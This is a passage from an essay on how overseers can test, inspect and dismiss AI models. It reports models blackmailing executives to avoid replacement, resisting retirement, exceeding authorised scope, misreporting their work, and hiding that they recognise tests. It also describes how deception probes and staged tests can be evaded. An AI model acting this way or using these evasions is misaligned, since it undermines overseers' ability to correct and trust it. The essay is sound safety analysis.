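Salib and Goldstein would give AGIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for torts (wrongs such as injury or property damage). AGIs would also need fair procedures in those lawsuits. Companies already have all these rights.

The package contains no general right to stay switched on, but it includes a claim against destruction. If people could destroy an AI deliberately or recklessly without legal consequences, any contract they offered it would look more like a threat. Salib and Goldstein think tort rights would give much of the same protection as the bare right they reject, and arguably more, though they leave the details open. A developer that deleted an AGI's weights would probably owe damages, if the law let somebody sue on the deleted system's behalf. It is less clear what a developer would owe for withdrawing a model and keeping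 its weights in storage, since the system would still exist but could not pursue its goals.

A customer could end its contract with an AGI as it would with any contractor, subject to any notice the AGI had negotiated. But an AGI with its own money could hire lawyers, as Anthropic did, and contest its dismissal for months. It would have assets to lose, which would make Hanson's contracts possible. It would also have the kind of stake in its own survival that Kolt warns against.

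Overseers would keep some of their present advantages. Salib and Goldstein oppose broad privacy rights for AIs, because AIs could use privacy to hide new abilities, and because conflict is more likely when each side is unsure how strong the other is. They also oppose a right to self-improvement and a right to reproduce, the latter because AIs can copy themselves so easily that they could soon outnumber humans.

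An AGI could still spend its earnings on weapons or influence. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law recognise its rights only while it does not use its wealth to become more able to harm humans. But someone would have to discover the violation, decide to act on it and take the rights away from a system that could now defend itself in court. Dismissing the AGI would involve much the same steps, and it would have more of the protections that make employees and firms hard to dismiss.

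### The moral argument

The moral argument is mostly about how overseers test and control a system, and less about whether they may stop using it. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) assume that developers may one day create AI systems that merit moral consideration, so that what happens to them matters for their own sake. Making such systems safe could easily involve treatment that would be gravely wrong if done to a human. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such systems, and that developers should wait until they have resolved the ethical problems. They don't claim that these problems are impossible to resolve, and they don't want developers to build unaligned systems instead.

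They set out ten challenges, each based on a wrong that developers could easily commit. The wrongs include wrongful destruction, systematic deception, inflicting suffering, brainwashing and stunting a mind's development. To illustrate the challenges, they imagine Emma, a brain emulation of the kind Shulman wrote about. A company called OpenMind creates her around 2080 from scans of thousands of volunteers.

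OpenMind wipes Emma's memory whenever she makes a choice it dislikes. It also wipes it regularly when she behaves well, so that she cannot form a plan against it. For many bureaucratic tasks, it resets her to a state in which she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice vacation. Shulman described a similar practice as a way to get more work out of emulations. A human treated this way would repeatedly lose parts of their life, but a chatbot instance would lose less because its memory usually lasts only as long as its task.

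The staged tests are harder to defend. OpenMind often tricks Emma into believing that she has escaped into the real world, then gives her fake opportunities to copy herself, change her goals or exterminate her enemies. Later it puts her through social exclusion, betrayal and bereavement to see whether her values hold. If Emma can suffer, some of these tests hurt her as well as deceive her. But telling her the truth would spoil the tests, because she could behave well until they were over.

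OpenMind also makes short-lived copies of Emma that each solve part of a problem and report the answer. It puts other copies in closed virtual worlds without telling them and gives them chances to conspire against humanity. That stage of testing takes about 10 billion years of subjective time. If each copy matters morally, ending one may be wrongful destruction, and running many copies multiplies every other wrong.

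OpenMind reads Emma's mind to change it. When its staff find a pattern of thought they consider a problem, an automated process alters her neural parameters to remove it, partly by repeatedly making her feel stress, anxiety or fear until she stops having the thought. The alteration is much more objectionable than the reading. Salib and Goldstein point out that denying AIs privacy would do less harm if AIs do not value privacy for its own sake. But overseers who only read a system's internals, without changing them, would have to accept whatever they found or dismiss the system.

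The main reply is that little evidence suggests present systems merit this concern. In the story, scientists have strong evidence that Emma is conscious, and her software mirrors the workings of a human brain. Language models do not resemble people in this way. Salib and Goldstein describe the science of consciousness as in its infancy. Some theories focus on how information flows through a mind, others on quantum effects in living brains or on a body's relationship to the world. A language model might satisfy a theory based on information flow, but it has neither a living brain nor a body. Philosophers also disagree about whether consciousness is enough for moral status or whether a being must also feel pain or pleasure.

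Bradley and Saad have a partial answer. They chose an emulation partly because useful emulations are not imminent, so nobody has an incentive to discount the interests of emulations. Companies do have an incentive to discount the interests of language models. They could also mass-produce a new system soon after aligning it, so a mistake about its moral status could affect an enormous number of copies before anyone corrected it.

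This is a good reason to take easy precautions now. It is a weaker reason to stop staging tests or erasing memories, because the benefits of these practices to people are much less doubtful than the harm to today's models. Better evidence of consciousness could change that. An overseer who gave up all these practices could still dismiss a system, but would find it much harder to learn whether there was a reason to dismiss it.

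### What developers have promised

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its models that see significant use, including internal use, for as long as the company exists. When it retires a model, it will also publish a report that includes an interview with the model. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi (2025) called these "excellent first steps" and had seen nothing comparable at other AI companies. Anthropic said it was also exploring ways to keep old models available once that became cheaper and simpler. It gave three reasons for these measures: the safety risk it had seen in tests like those on Opus 4, a future in which models are more closely involved in users' lives, and its uncertainty about whether models have any welfare to protect.

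Keeping a model's weights rules out deletion, at least while Anthropic exists and keeps its promise, but Anthropic can still take the model out of work. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* still describes retirement as necessary because of the cost and complexity of keeping old models available to the public. Under *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's public retirement policy, the company notifies affected customers, and requests to a retired model fail. The policy has four stages (active, legacy, deprecated and retired), and the model has no say in any of them.

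Anthropic guarantees sixty days' notice before a model stops accepting requests, according to *Nothing Lasts Forever*, and it retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026. In November, TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) listed more retirements due within weeks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was tentatively due to retire on 30 November, and OpenAI planned to withdraw the original GPT-5 models from its service for developers on 11 December.

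Overseers may even be more willing to dismiss a model they can bring back, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But stored weights make it harder to be sure a dismissal will last, because someone could steal the weights of a dangerous model or later managers could put it back to work. Anthropic's promise to store weights depends on how much people used a model, and a widely used model may turn out to be dangerous.

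Users have done more to delay a dismissal than any of these promises. OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2025, reversed the decision after a backlash, and retired the model six months later, on 13 February 2026. OpenAI wanted to keep these users as customers, although they had no legal right to the model.

| Concession | Effect on dismissal | Effect on deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps the weights | None; easier to reverse | Rules it out while the promise holds |
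| Anthropic interviews retiring models | Adds a task, but no veto | None |
| Anthropic gives customers sixty days' notice | Delays a planned retirement | None |
| Anthropic explores continued access | None yet; could limit retirement later | None |
| OpenAI reversed GPT-4o's retirement | Delayed it by six months | None |

### What models say about retirement

Tessera and Janus (2025), founders of the language model research group Anima Labs, argue in *On Deprecations* that retiring language models is wrong because it is at least partly irreversible and closes off options too early. Keeping the weights answers part of this objection, but users and outside researchers still lose access to the model while it is retired. If developers accepted the argument in full, they could no longer retire a model just because it was old or expensive to run.

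*Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an essay written on behalf of Anima Labs, offers evidence that many models object to their own retirement. Some of this evidence comes from Still Alive, the lab's published dataset of conversations with models about the subject. In one, Claude Opus 4 described its reaction to the thought of ending as "a tightening. A pulling-back." Older Claude models were strongly averse to retirement, and newer ones significantly less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted psychologically to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic, in ways that damage them. The essay is unfinished, and the lab's founders did not review it before Starlight published it.

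Training is a simpler explanation for the change. Anthropic has said that dealing with resistance to shutdown partly means training models to view retirement more positively. If this training works, newer models will object less, but the training might change only what they say. Zvi writes in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that Claude Opus 4.7 answers questions about its welfare as if someone had trained it on how to answer them. He is unsure what happened in training and says Anthropic is investigating.

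The older models' objections are also open to doubt. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people and fictional machines that fear death, so a model may produce such objections without feeling anything. The wording of a question can also change the answer, and Zvi likewise thinks context heavily influences Anthropic's retirement interviews. Without some independent check, neither the older models' distress nor the newer models' calm reveals much about their welfare.

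Overseers also need to know whether a model would resist dismissal, and interviews are poor evidence of that. A model could say that it dreads retirement but do nothing to prevent it, or say that it doesn't mind and then copy its weights to another server. Tests of what a model does when it expects to be replaced, like those run on Opus 4, are better evidence.

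## Testing copies before deployment

Most employers test candidates before hiring them, which helps them avoid having to dismiss bad hires later, but the tests are weak predictors of job performance. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined decades of research that compared test scores with job performance. It reports correlations, where 0 means that the scores predict nothing and 1 means that they predict performance perfectly. Structured interviews, in which interviewers ask every candidate the same planned questions, had the highest correlation, at 0.42. Work samples, in which candidates do part of the job, reached 0.33, and unstructured interviews reached 0.19.

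A follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), compares the new figures with estimates from 1998 that psychologists had cited thousands of times. The last column below converts each new figure into the chance that, of two candidates picked at random, the one with the higher score is the better worker (a coin toss would be right 50 percent of the time). The conversion assumes that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

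| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Higher scorer is the better worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

The old figures were too high mainly because of a statistical correction. Employers only see the performance of people they hired, whose scores often vary less than those of all applicants, and this makes the correlation between scores and performance look weaker than it is. Researchers adjust the correlation upwards to compensate. But about 80 percent of the studies tested people who already worked for the company and had nearly always been hired on some other basis, so their scores usually varied almost as much as applicants' scores.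 Researchers applied the large correction to these studies anyway.

Employers can predict performance better by combining methods. Across all combinations of up to five common ones, the average correlation with performance is 0.47, which still leaves more than three quarters of the variation unexplained. Results also differ a lot between workplaces. In about one setting in ten, the correlation for structured interviews falls below 0.18.

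### What changes when the candidate can be copied

Work-sample tests suit only people who already have the skills, so they are little use for entry-level jobs that people learn after they start. Even when a company can test a human candidate, it usually sees a nervous person for a single afternoon. A language model is already trained, so a company that wants one to answer customer emails can give it last month's emails and compare its replies with the ones its staff sent. The company can run thousands of instances at once on different emails, all with the same weights as the instances that will later do the work.

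The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the sixth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, compares this kind of testing with psychology. Controlled experiments on people are slow and expensive, and ethics and law restrict them. A tester who sees a model do something alarming can restage the situation, changing one detail at a time, until it is clear which detail matters. Other AI systems can do much of this work at computer speed. Carlsmith imagines a button that a developer could press after each change to the training to see a summary of how the model behaves in every situation that testers can safely stage. He expects models will soon undergo far more testing than people do, even applicants for positions of great trust.

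Testers can also stage situations that no employer could decently put a job candidate through, such as being told that they are about to lose their job and having a way to stop it. If the model behaves badly, the developer can reject it without ending anyone's career. Testers can repeat the test on a thousand more instances, none of which will remember the earlier runs, although descriptions of a well-known test can end up in the training data of later models.

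### How many tests are enough

Suppose overseers run *n* tests and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The overseers can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any failure rate that would make a clean run less than 5 percent likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03 percent. If the model does 10 million tasks a day, it could fail 3,000 times a day.

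| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day at 10 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

These are upper bounds, and the true rate may be zero, but they show why a long clean record means less for a model than for an employee. However many tests a model passes without a failure, the bound allows about three failures in the same number of further tasks. By this reasoning, an employee who makes no serious mistake in 250 working days might make three in the next 250, which many employers would accept. A model that passes 10,000 tests might likewise fail three times in its next 10,000 tasks, and at 10 million tasks a day it completes those in under 90 seconds.

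The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble the real work, and that every failure is noticed. Testers who run each of ten scenarios a thousand times get 10,000 results but learn little about an eleventh scenario. If the checker, often another AI system, catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

### Forecasting failures that the tests missed

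Most overseers cannot run thirty million tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to learn more from fewer tests. An ordinary test records only whether the model failed, but a prompt that the model handled safely once might still produce a dangerous answer one time in a thousand. The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, estimate this probability for each prompt, either by sampling many answers to it or by calculating how likely the model is to give one particular answer.

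Most of the danger often comes from the few riskiest prompts, and more use brings riskier ones. The method relies on a regular pattern in which the logarithm of the highest probability of a dangerous answer shrinks towards zero by about the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Say the riskiest of 100 prompts produces a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 prompts does so once in 1,000 tries. The natural logarithms are −9.2 and −6.9, so the second is three quarters of the first. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have a logarithm of −5.2, or about one dangerous answer in 180 tries. For 100,000 prompts, the logarithm will be −3.9, or about one in 50.

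Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten riskiest prompts in the test set instead of two invented points. They justify this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, these extremes follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution.

To check the method, researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all seeking instructions for making it. They then used small samples of these prompts to forecast how risky the worst prompt would be in much larger samples. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk, compared with 72 percent across all sample sizes. The average error was roughly a factor of 50, so the forecasts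 that missed must have missed badly. Forecasts that were too low, which should worry overseers most, occurred 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that extrapolated from the average prompt.

Jones and colleagues also tried the method on behaviour relevant to dismissal. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding being taken offline and moving its weights elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points when nothing in the test set had made the bad choice more likely than the alternatives, which is when overseers would most need a forecast. They acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in a more open-ended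 situation.

A failure can become likely over enough prompts, even if no single prompt is very risky. If each of 10 million daily tasks has a one in 10 million chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure that day is 63 percent. The forecasts can include this cumulative risk, but they assume that future prompts will resemble the test prompts. That may not hold, because attackers change their methods when the old ones fail and customers find new uses for a model. The experiments also covered deployments at most about a thousand times larger than the test set. At that ratio, 10,000 tests correspond to only one day of 10 million tasks.

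Jones and colleagues suggest running the same calculation while a model is in use, to estimate how much longer it can continue at low risk. This could give overseers a reason to suspend a model before it had done any harm. A British employer who dismissed a long-serving employee because of a forecast like this would struggle to defend the dismissal at a tribunal.

### Tests in which the model faces replacement

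The best-known tests of how models respond to dismissal come from Anthropic. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company and gave them a goal, such as serving American interests. The model learned from the emails that the company had changed direction and would replace it with a system that shared the company's new goals, and that the executive behind the replacement was having an affair. The model could send messages without approval.

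Many of the models used the affair to threaten the executive. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79. The scenario gave the model a secret, a motive and few alternatives, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models would blackmail people at work. They are much stronger evidence that the models were capable of it, which a single run would have been enough to show.

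Models also resorted to blackmail when their replacement shared their goals. Salib and Goldstein assume that a system resists dismissal only because dismissal would stop it from reaching its goal, which makes this result odd, since the successor would carry on the work. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) suggests instead that models learn to please people to manage a threat, and turn to coercion when pleasing people can't remove it. But the paper also cites work by Gomez in which two models made coercive threats with no conflict of goals and no imminent threat to their autonomy, which is hard to explain as a response to a threat. The models may have been continuing a story that seemed to call for blackmail.

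A blackmail rate also doesn't distinguish between other responses, such as a polite farewell and a forged order. *Thought Branches* (2025), a study of how models reason, sorts responses to a similar scenario into acceptance, professional appeal, deception, whistleblowing, veiled threats and explicit blackmail, and scores resistance from 0 to 10. Overseers would be unwise to reject a model for explaining its value to the company, as any employee might, but they would have better reason to reject one that poses as the chief executive to cancel the shutdown. GPT-4.1-mini classified the responses, so the results depend on whether it can tell another model's appeal from a veiled threat.

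For 2026 models, developers have published results on a wider range of misconduct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test based on an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so in 48 percent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0 percent. That is a large improvement, but under the 3/*n* bound, even zero failures in 300 cases would be compatible with a failure rate of 1 percent.

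Anthropic publishes its test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to the card for Claude Opus 4.8, that model took far fewer reckless and destructive actions and was much less likely than any earlier Claude model to keep quiet about flawed code. Mythos 5, released in June 2026, behaved about as well overall, but it still sometimes acted recklessly or destructively to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals indicated that it was aware of crossing a line as it did so.

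### Models that recognise a test

Lynch and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before it acted, whether the situation was real or a test. It used blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. If the higher figure is closer to how the model would act once deployed, a test that it always recognized would understate the risk of blackmail by a factor of about eight.

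The comparison has a weakness, because nobody assigned these beliefs at random. Something else about a run, such as how seriously the model took the emails, may have affected both its conclusion and its behaviour. A model's stated belief may also differ from what drives its choices. But the model's suspicion probably contributed to the eightfold difference.

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's belief, correct or not, that it is being tested. They can easily count the runs in which a model mentions this belief, but the count misses runs in which it suspects a test and doesn't say so. According to Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than Opus 4.5 did, but could often tell them from real use without saying so. A developer that looked only at the written reasoning could have mistaken the drop in mentions for an improvement.

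Later models had the same problem. Opus 4.8 showed signs of evaluation awareness and tended to reason about how its answers would be graded. Anthropic thought these had only modest effects on its behaviour but called them "trends worth watching". In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. It also described Mythos 5's rates of evaluation awareness as significant, and said the model did not always put this awareness into words.

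*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic underestimates the model's evaluation awareness. It also objects that many of the AI systems Anthropic uses to judge the results come from the same family as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. The critique concludes that some of Anthropic's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

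Human candidates always know when they are being interviewed, and employers still learn something from interviews. Evaluation awareness therefore removes part of the advantage overseers had over employers, but may leave them no worse off than employers. It also matters more for some results than for others. A model that behaves well in a test it has recognised may behave badly elsewhere. If a model resorts to blackmail while believing that the situation is real, overseers have learned something important, regardless of how other models behave. Blackmail is harder to interpret when the model thinks the situation is fictional, because it may just be playing a part.

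Developers can make tests harder for a model to spot by building them from real conversations and files. They can also use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity, to look for signs that it suspects a test but doesn't say so.

### The chance to escape

Carlsmith's main worry would remain even if models couldn't recognise tests. Overseers can't give a model a real chance to escape human authority just to see what it does. If it took the chance, for example by copying its weights to servers that nobody else controls, they might never get to correct the mistake. They have to predict its behaviour in dangerous situations from its behaviour in safe ones, where misbehaving has no terrible consequences, and be right the first time. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

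Testers can fake the opportunity, as Lynch and colleagues did with the company's emails. Carlsmith thinks convincing fakes would do much to solve the problem, but he doesn't think overseers can count on them. A model smarter than its testers may recognise the fake and wait for a real opportunity. Some opportunities are also much easier to recognise than to imitate. If a model's chance to escape depended on a major new technology, the testers would need a convincing imitation of technology that doesn't exist yet. Carlsmith sees some promise in directly altering a model's internals to change what it believes, and in adding noise to its weights or activity to bring out behaviour it may be hiding.

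Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* compares the overseers' position to King Lear's. Lear judges his daughters by how they treat him while he still has a kingdom to give away, and learns what two of them think of him after he has given it away. Karnofsky also borrows an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can't check references and has to rely on interviews or work trials. Some candidates want to help, some want to please, and some want to steal the money, but they may all do equally well in a trial designed by a child.

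Carlsmith doesn't think the problem is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, though Bob has never had one. Overseers can also practise predicting behaviour in new situations when little is at stake. Carlsmith imagines a developer that has trained a model not to press a button that would give it more computing power. The developer wants to know whether the model will press the button the first time it talks to a Miami Dolphins fan. The developer can also leave fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of the training, then test whether the model presses the button when it talks to them. If it doesn't, it probably won't with Dolphins fans either.

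This reasoning fails if the model is deliberately deceiving its testers, because it would then behave well with every group until the button was worth pressing. Even if the model is honest, a real chance at power may differ from every safe imitation in some way that matters. Carlsmith points out that nobody can test how a human candidate would handle absolute power either. He thinks it may not be hard to reach a point where a model of roughly human ability is easier to trust with that power than a person, but he also says that matching the standard for people isn't enough if the result is a catastrophe.

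Most reasons to reject a model are ordinary faults, such as ignoring instructions or misreporting its work, which tests can reveal without putting anyone in danger. Tests can't settle whether a model would accept dismissal if it had the power to prevent it. Overseers don't need to know this as long as they deny the model that power by limiting its access to the outside world and to the machines that run it. The answer matters once a model has so much access that they could remove it only if it chose not to resist, and by then even a perfect test record is weak evidence.

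### OpenAI's rejection of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users about its work.

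Since GPT-6.1 was not yet in use outside OpenAI, rejecting it was far simpler than removing Claude from the Pentagon. No customer had built a product on the model, so OpenAI did not need a six-month handover, and nobody had a contract to enforce. OpenAI still lost a planned launch while competing with Anthropic for business customers. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* describes the decision as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, saw it as a clear sign that misbehaving agents could slow the industry's progress.

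The fault was partly a side effect of an improvement OpenAI wanted. GPT-6.1 had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of stopping short, a habit OpenAI calls "model laziness". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it remains hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it persist through obstacles. A customer who saw only the finished work might well have preferred GPT-6.1 to its predecessor, and would have learned about the unauthorised steps later, if at all.

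The case also shows why a developer has to test every new version. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on OpenAI's test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target, yet its successor fell short on staying within scope. Jain said GPT-6.1 did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but The Wall Street Journal did not report which ones. Customers and regulators therefore had to rely on OpenAI's own account of its findings, as they would have if it had decided the model was safe.

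OpenAI rejected the finished model but kept the base model, the version that further training turns into a product. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to look for the cause of the problems and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the behaviour developers want. If the rewards depend on the same tests that exposed the deception, the model may learn to deceive in ways those tests don't catch. Carlsmith recommends keeping some detection methods out of training and using them only to check the result. If the developer keeps retraining until the model passes these checks, this can also select for well-hidden deception, but he expects that to happen more slowly.

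OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after it rejected GPT-6.1. It had also resumed training its most capable models, this time without internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

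## Inspecting a model's internals

A manager who suspects an employee of lying can question them and check their work, but usually can't use a lie detector. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act, in force since 27 December 1988, generally bars American employers from giving lie detector tests to staff or job applicants, according to the Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008). Employers also may not dismiss or discipline anyone for refusing a test, according to Boston University's *Polygraph Protection Act*. The law does not apply to federal, state and local governments, and it exempts some national security work. Employees and applicants can sue over violations, according to the Department of Labor's poster *Employee Polygraph Protection Act* (2022).

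The Act protects people, so a developer can inspect a model as often as it likes, and in far more detail than a polygraph allows. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list in each of its layers. The last layer's numbers determine which token the model is likely to produce next. The developer can record all these numbers without affecting the model's answer. A customer who rents access to the model can't record them, because the computation happens on someone else's machines. A regulator usually needs the developer's cooperation.

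### Seeing the numbers and understanding them

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue in "AI is easy to control" that AI systems are "white boxes", because developers can calculate which changes to a model's weights would produce better behaviour. Parents and teachers can't do this for a child's brain, which is a "black box" in Pope and Belrose's terms. They also expect training to remove secret plots, because the circuitry used for plotting could instead help the model do its task better.

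In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes agrees that developers can view any of a model's billions of weights and activations, which nobody can do even for a mouse. But if a model reliably answers "apple" to a certain prompt, finding a satisfying explanation of why it didn't answer "banana" might take decades. If an airplane tends to pitch left in unusually low air pressure, its designers can probably work out why fairly quickly. Byrnes thinks both sides should accept that a model's internals are visible but hard to explain, and stop arguing about whether to call AI a "white box" or a "black box". Neither fact, on its own, makes him optimistic or pessimistic.

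Byrnes is less persuaded that training would remove a secret plot, because people can harbour a secret desire for years without acting on it, and their brains don't necessarily overwrite it. He expects future AI to learn in a more brain-like way, so he doubts the argument will apply to it. For systems trained like today's language models, he finds much of the essay plausible, but also some pessimistic accounts.

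Judge Rao could therefore call Claude a "fundamental black box" although Anthropic can read every number in it. But overseers can dismiss a model without a complete explanation of how it works. An employer who fires someone for lying needs to know that they lied, not how their brain produced the lie. If some pattern in a model's activations reliably accompanied lying, overseers could use it as evidence of lying without understanding the rest of the model.

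### How a probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that looks for such a pattern. The best-known one for deception, called the Apollo probe, comes from a 2025 paper by Goldowsky-Dill and others. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, rebuilt it in four steps:

1. They give the model short factual statements, some after an instruction to be honest and others after an instruction to deceive.
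2. They record the activations in one layer for the last five tokens of each statement, which they have cut slightly short.
3. They fit a formula that separates the two groups. A common choice is *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*w·h* + *b*)), where *h* is the list of activations, *w* gives each activation a positive or negative coefficient, and *b* is a constant. The fitting adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is mostly near 1 for deception and near 0 for honesty.
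4. They run the probe on the model's answers to ordinary requests and set the threshold so that it flags only 1 percent of them.

The probe checks a new answer by averaging its scores over the answer's tokens, excluding any written reasoning, and flags the answer if the average exceeds the threshold. This takes far less computation than producing the answer, so a developer could check every answer a model gives. A probe's coefficients fit only one model's activations, so Cooney and colleagues trained new probes for each model they tested.

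Another probe relies on a follow-up question. After the model answers, researchers ask whether it lied in its last message and record its activations as it says yes or no. Even if the model says no, the probe can flag the denial if the activations resemble those from earlier cases in which the model had lied.

### How well probes detect lies

Goldowsky-Dill and others reported that their probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers with 1 percent false alarms. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by following the published code, which appears to differ from the paper. The code set the threshold for flagging an answer using the scores of individual tokens instead of averages for whole answers. When they set the threshold as the paper described, the probe caught 73.2 percent of deceptive answers on the same role-playing test. The original paper had warned that the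 choice of threshold was unstable. An overseer who relied on the published figure would have expected the probe to miss at most 4 in 100 deceptive answers on this test, but it would have missed about 27.

Both figures come from models instructed to lie. Overseers worry more about a model that lies because of something it learned in training, so Cooney and colleagues ran two kinds of test. In the first, they used 64 different prompts to tell 31 open models of widely varying size to lie about trivia questions that each model had answered correctly.

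For the second, the researchers trained 13 models to hide something. One kind of model acted as if the user was a woman but denied having any information about the user's gender. When a user asked for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", it chose the feminine *allée*. The researchers kept only cases where the model's written reasoning showed that it held the belief it denied, because a model that has learned to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Many models in earlier studies may have learned to say false things without believing them to be false, so a probe that didn't classify them as lying might have been right.

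The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.50. In the last row, the model answers 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a possible lie, and the classifier looks for a pattern in how likely each answer was. This classifier doesn't read activations.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
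| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

If the Apollo probe's false alarm rate stayed at 1 percent, a score of 0.52 means it caught only about 5 percent of the trained lies. Given one lie and one honest answer, it would still score the lie higher about 75 percent of the time, but the threshold that suited ordinary answers no longer separated the two well.

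The probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers instructed an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, the Apollo probe did no better than guessing, so it probably can't detect this kind of lie, however the model learned to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the instructed model, which suggests that training lowered its score.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also notes that detectors often fail when researchers apply them to a new type of lie, particularly if nothing in the conversation reveals the lie. An overseer would most want a probe for those lies, since a lie that contradicts the conversation is visible without one. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which tests eight earlier probes, notes that many "deception" probes have effectively learned to detect lies specifically. An employee can deceive a manager with a carefully chosen true statement,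 and a model could presumably get past such a probe in the same way.

Encouragingly, among models told to lie, all the detectors worked better on more capable models. Nobody knows whether this holds for models that learned to lie in training, and Cooney and colleagues did not test models trained to evade a probe.

### How often a flag is right

Even a much better probe would produce mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose a probe catches 95 percent of deceptive cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones, and that 1 case in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million cases, it would catch 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 flags, or about 0.9 percent, would be correct.

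| Deceptive cases per million | Correct flags | False alarms | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |

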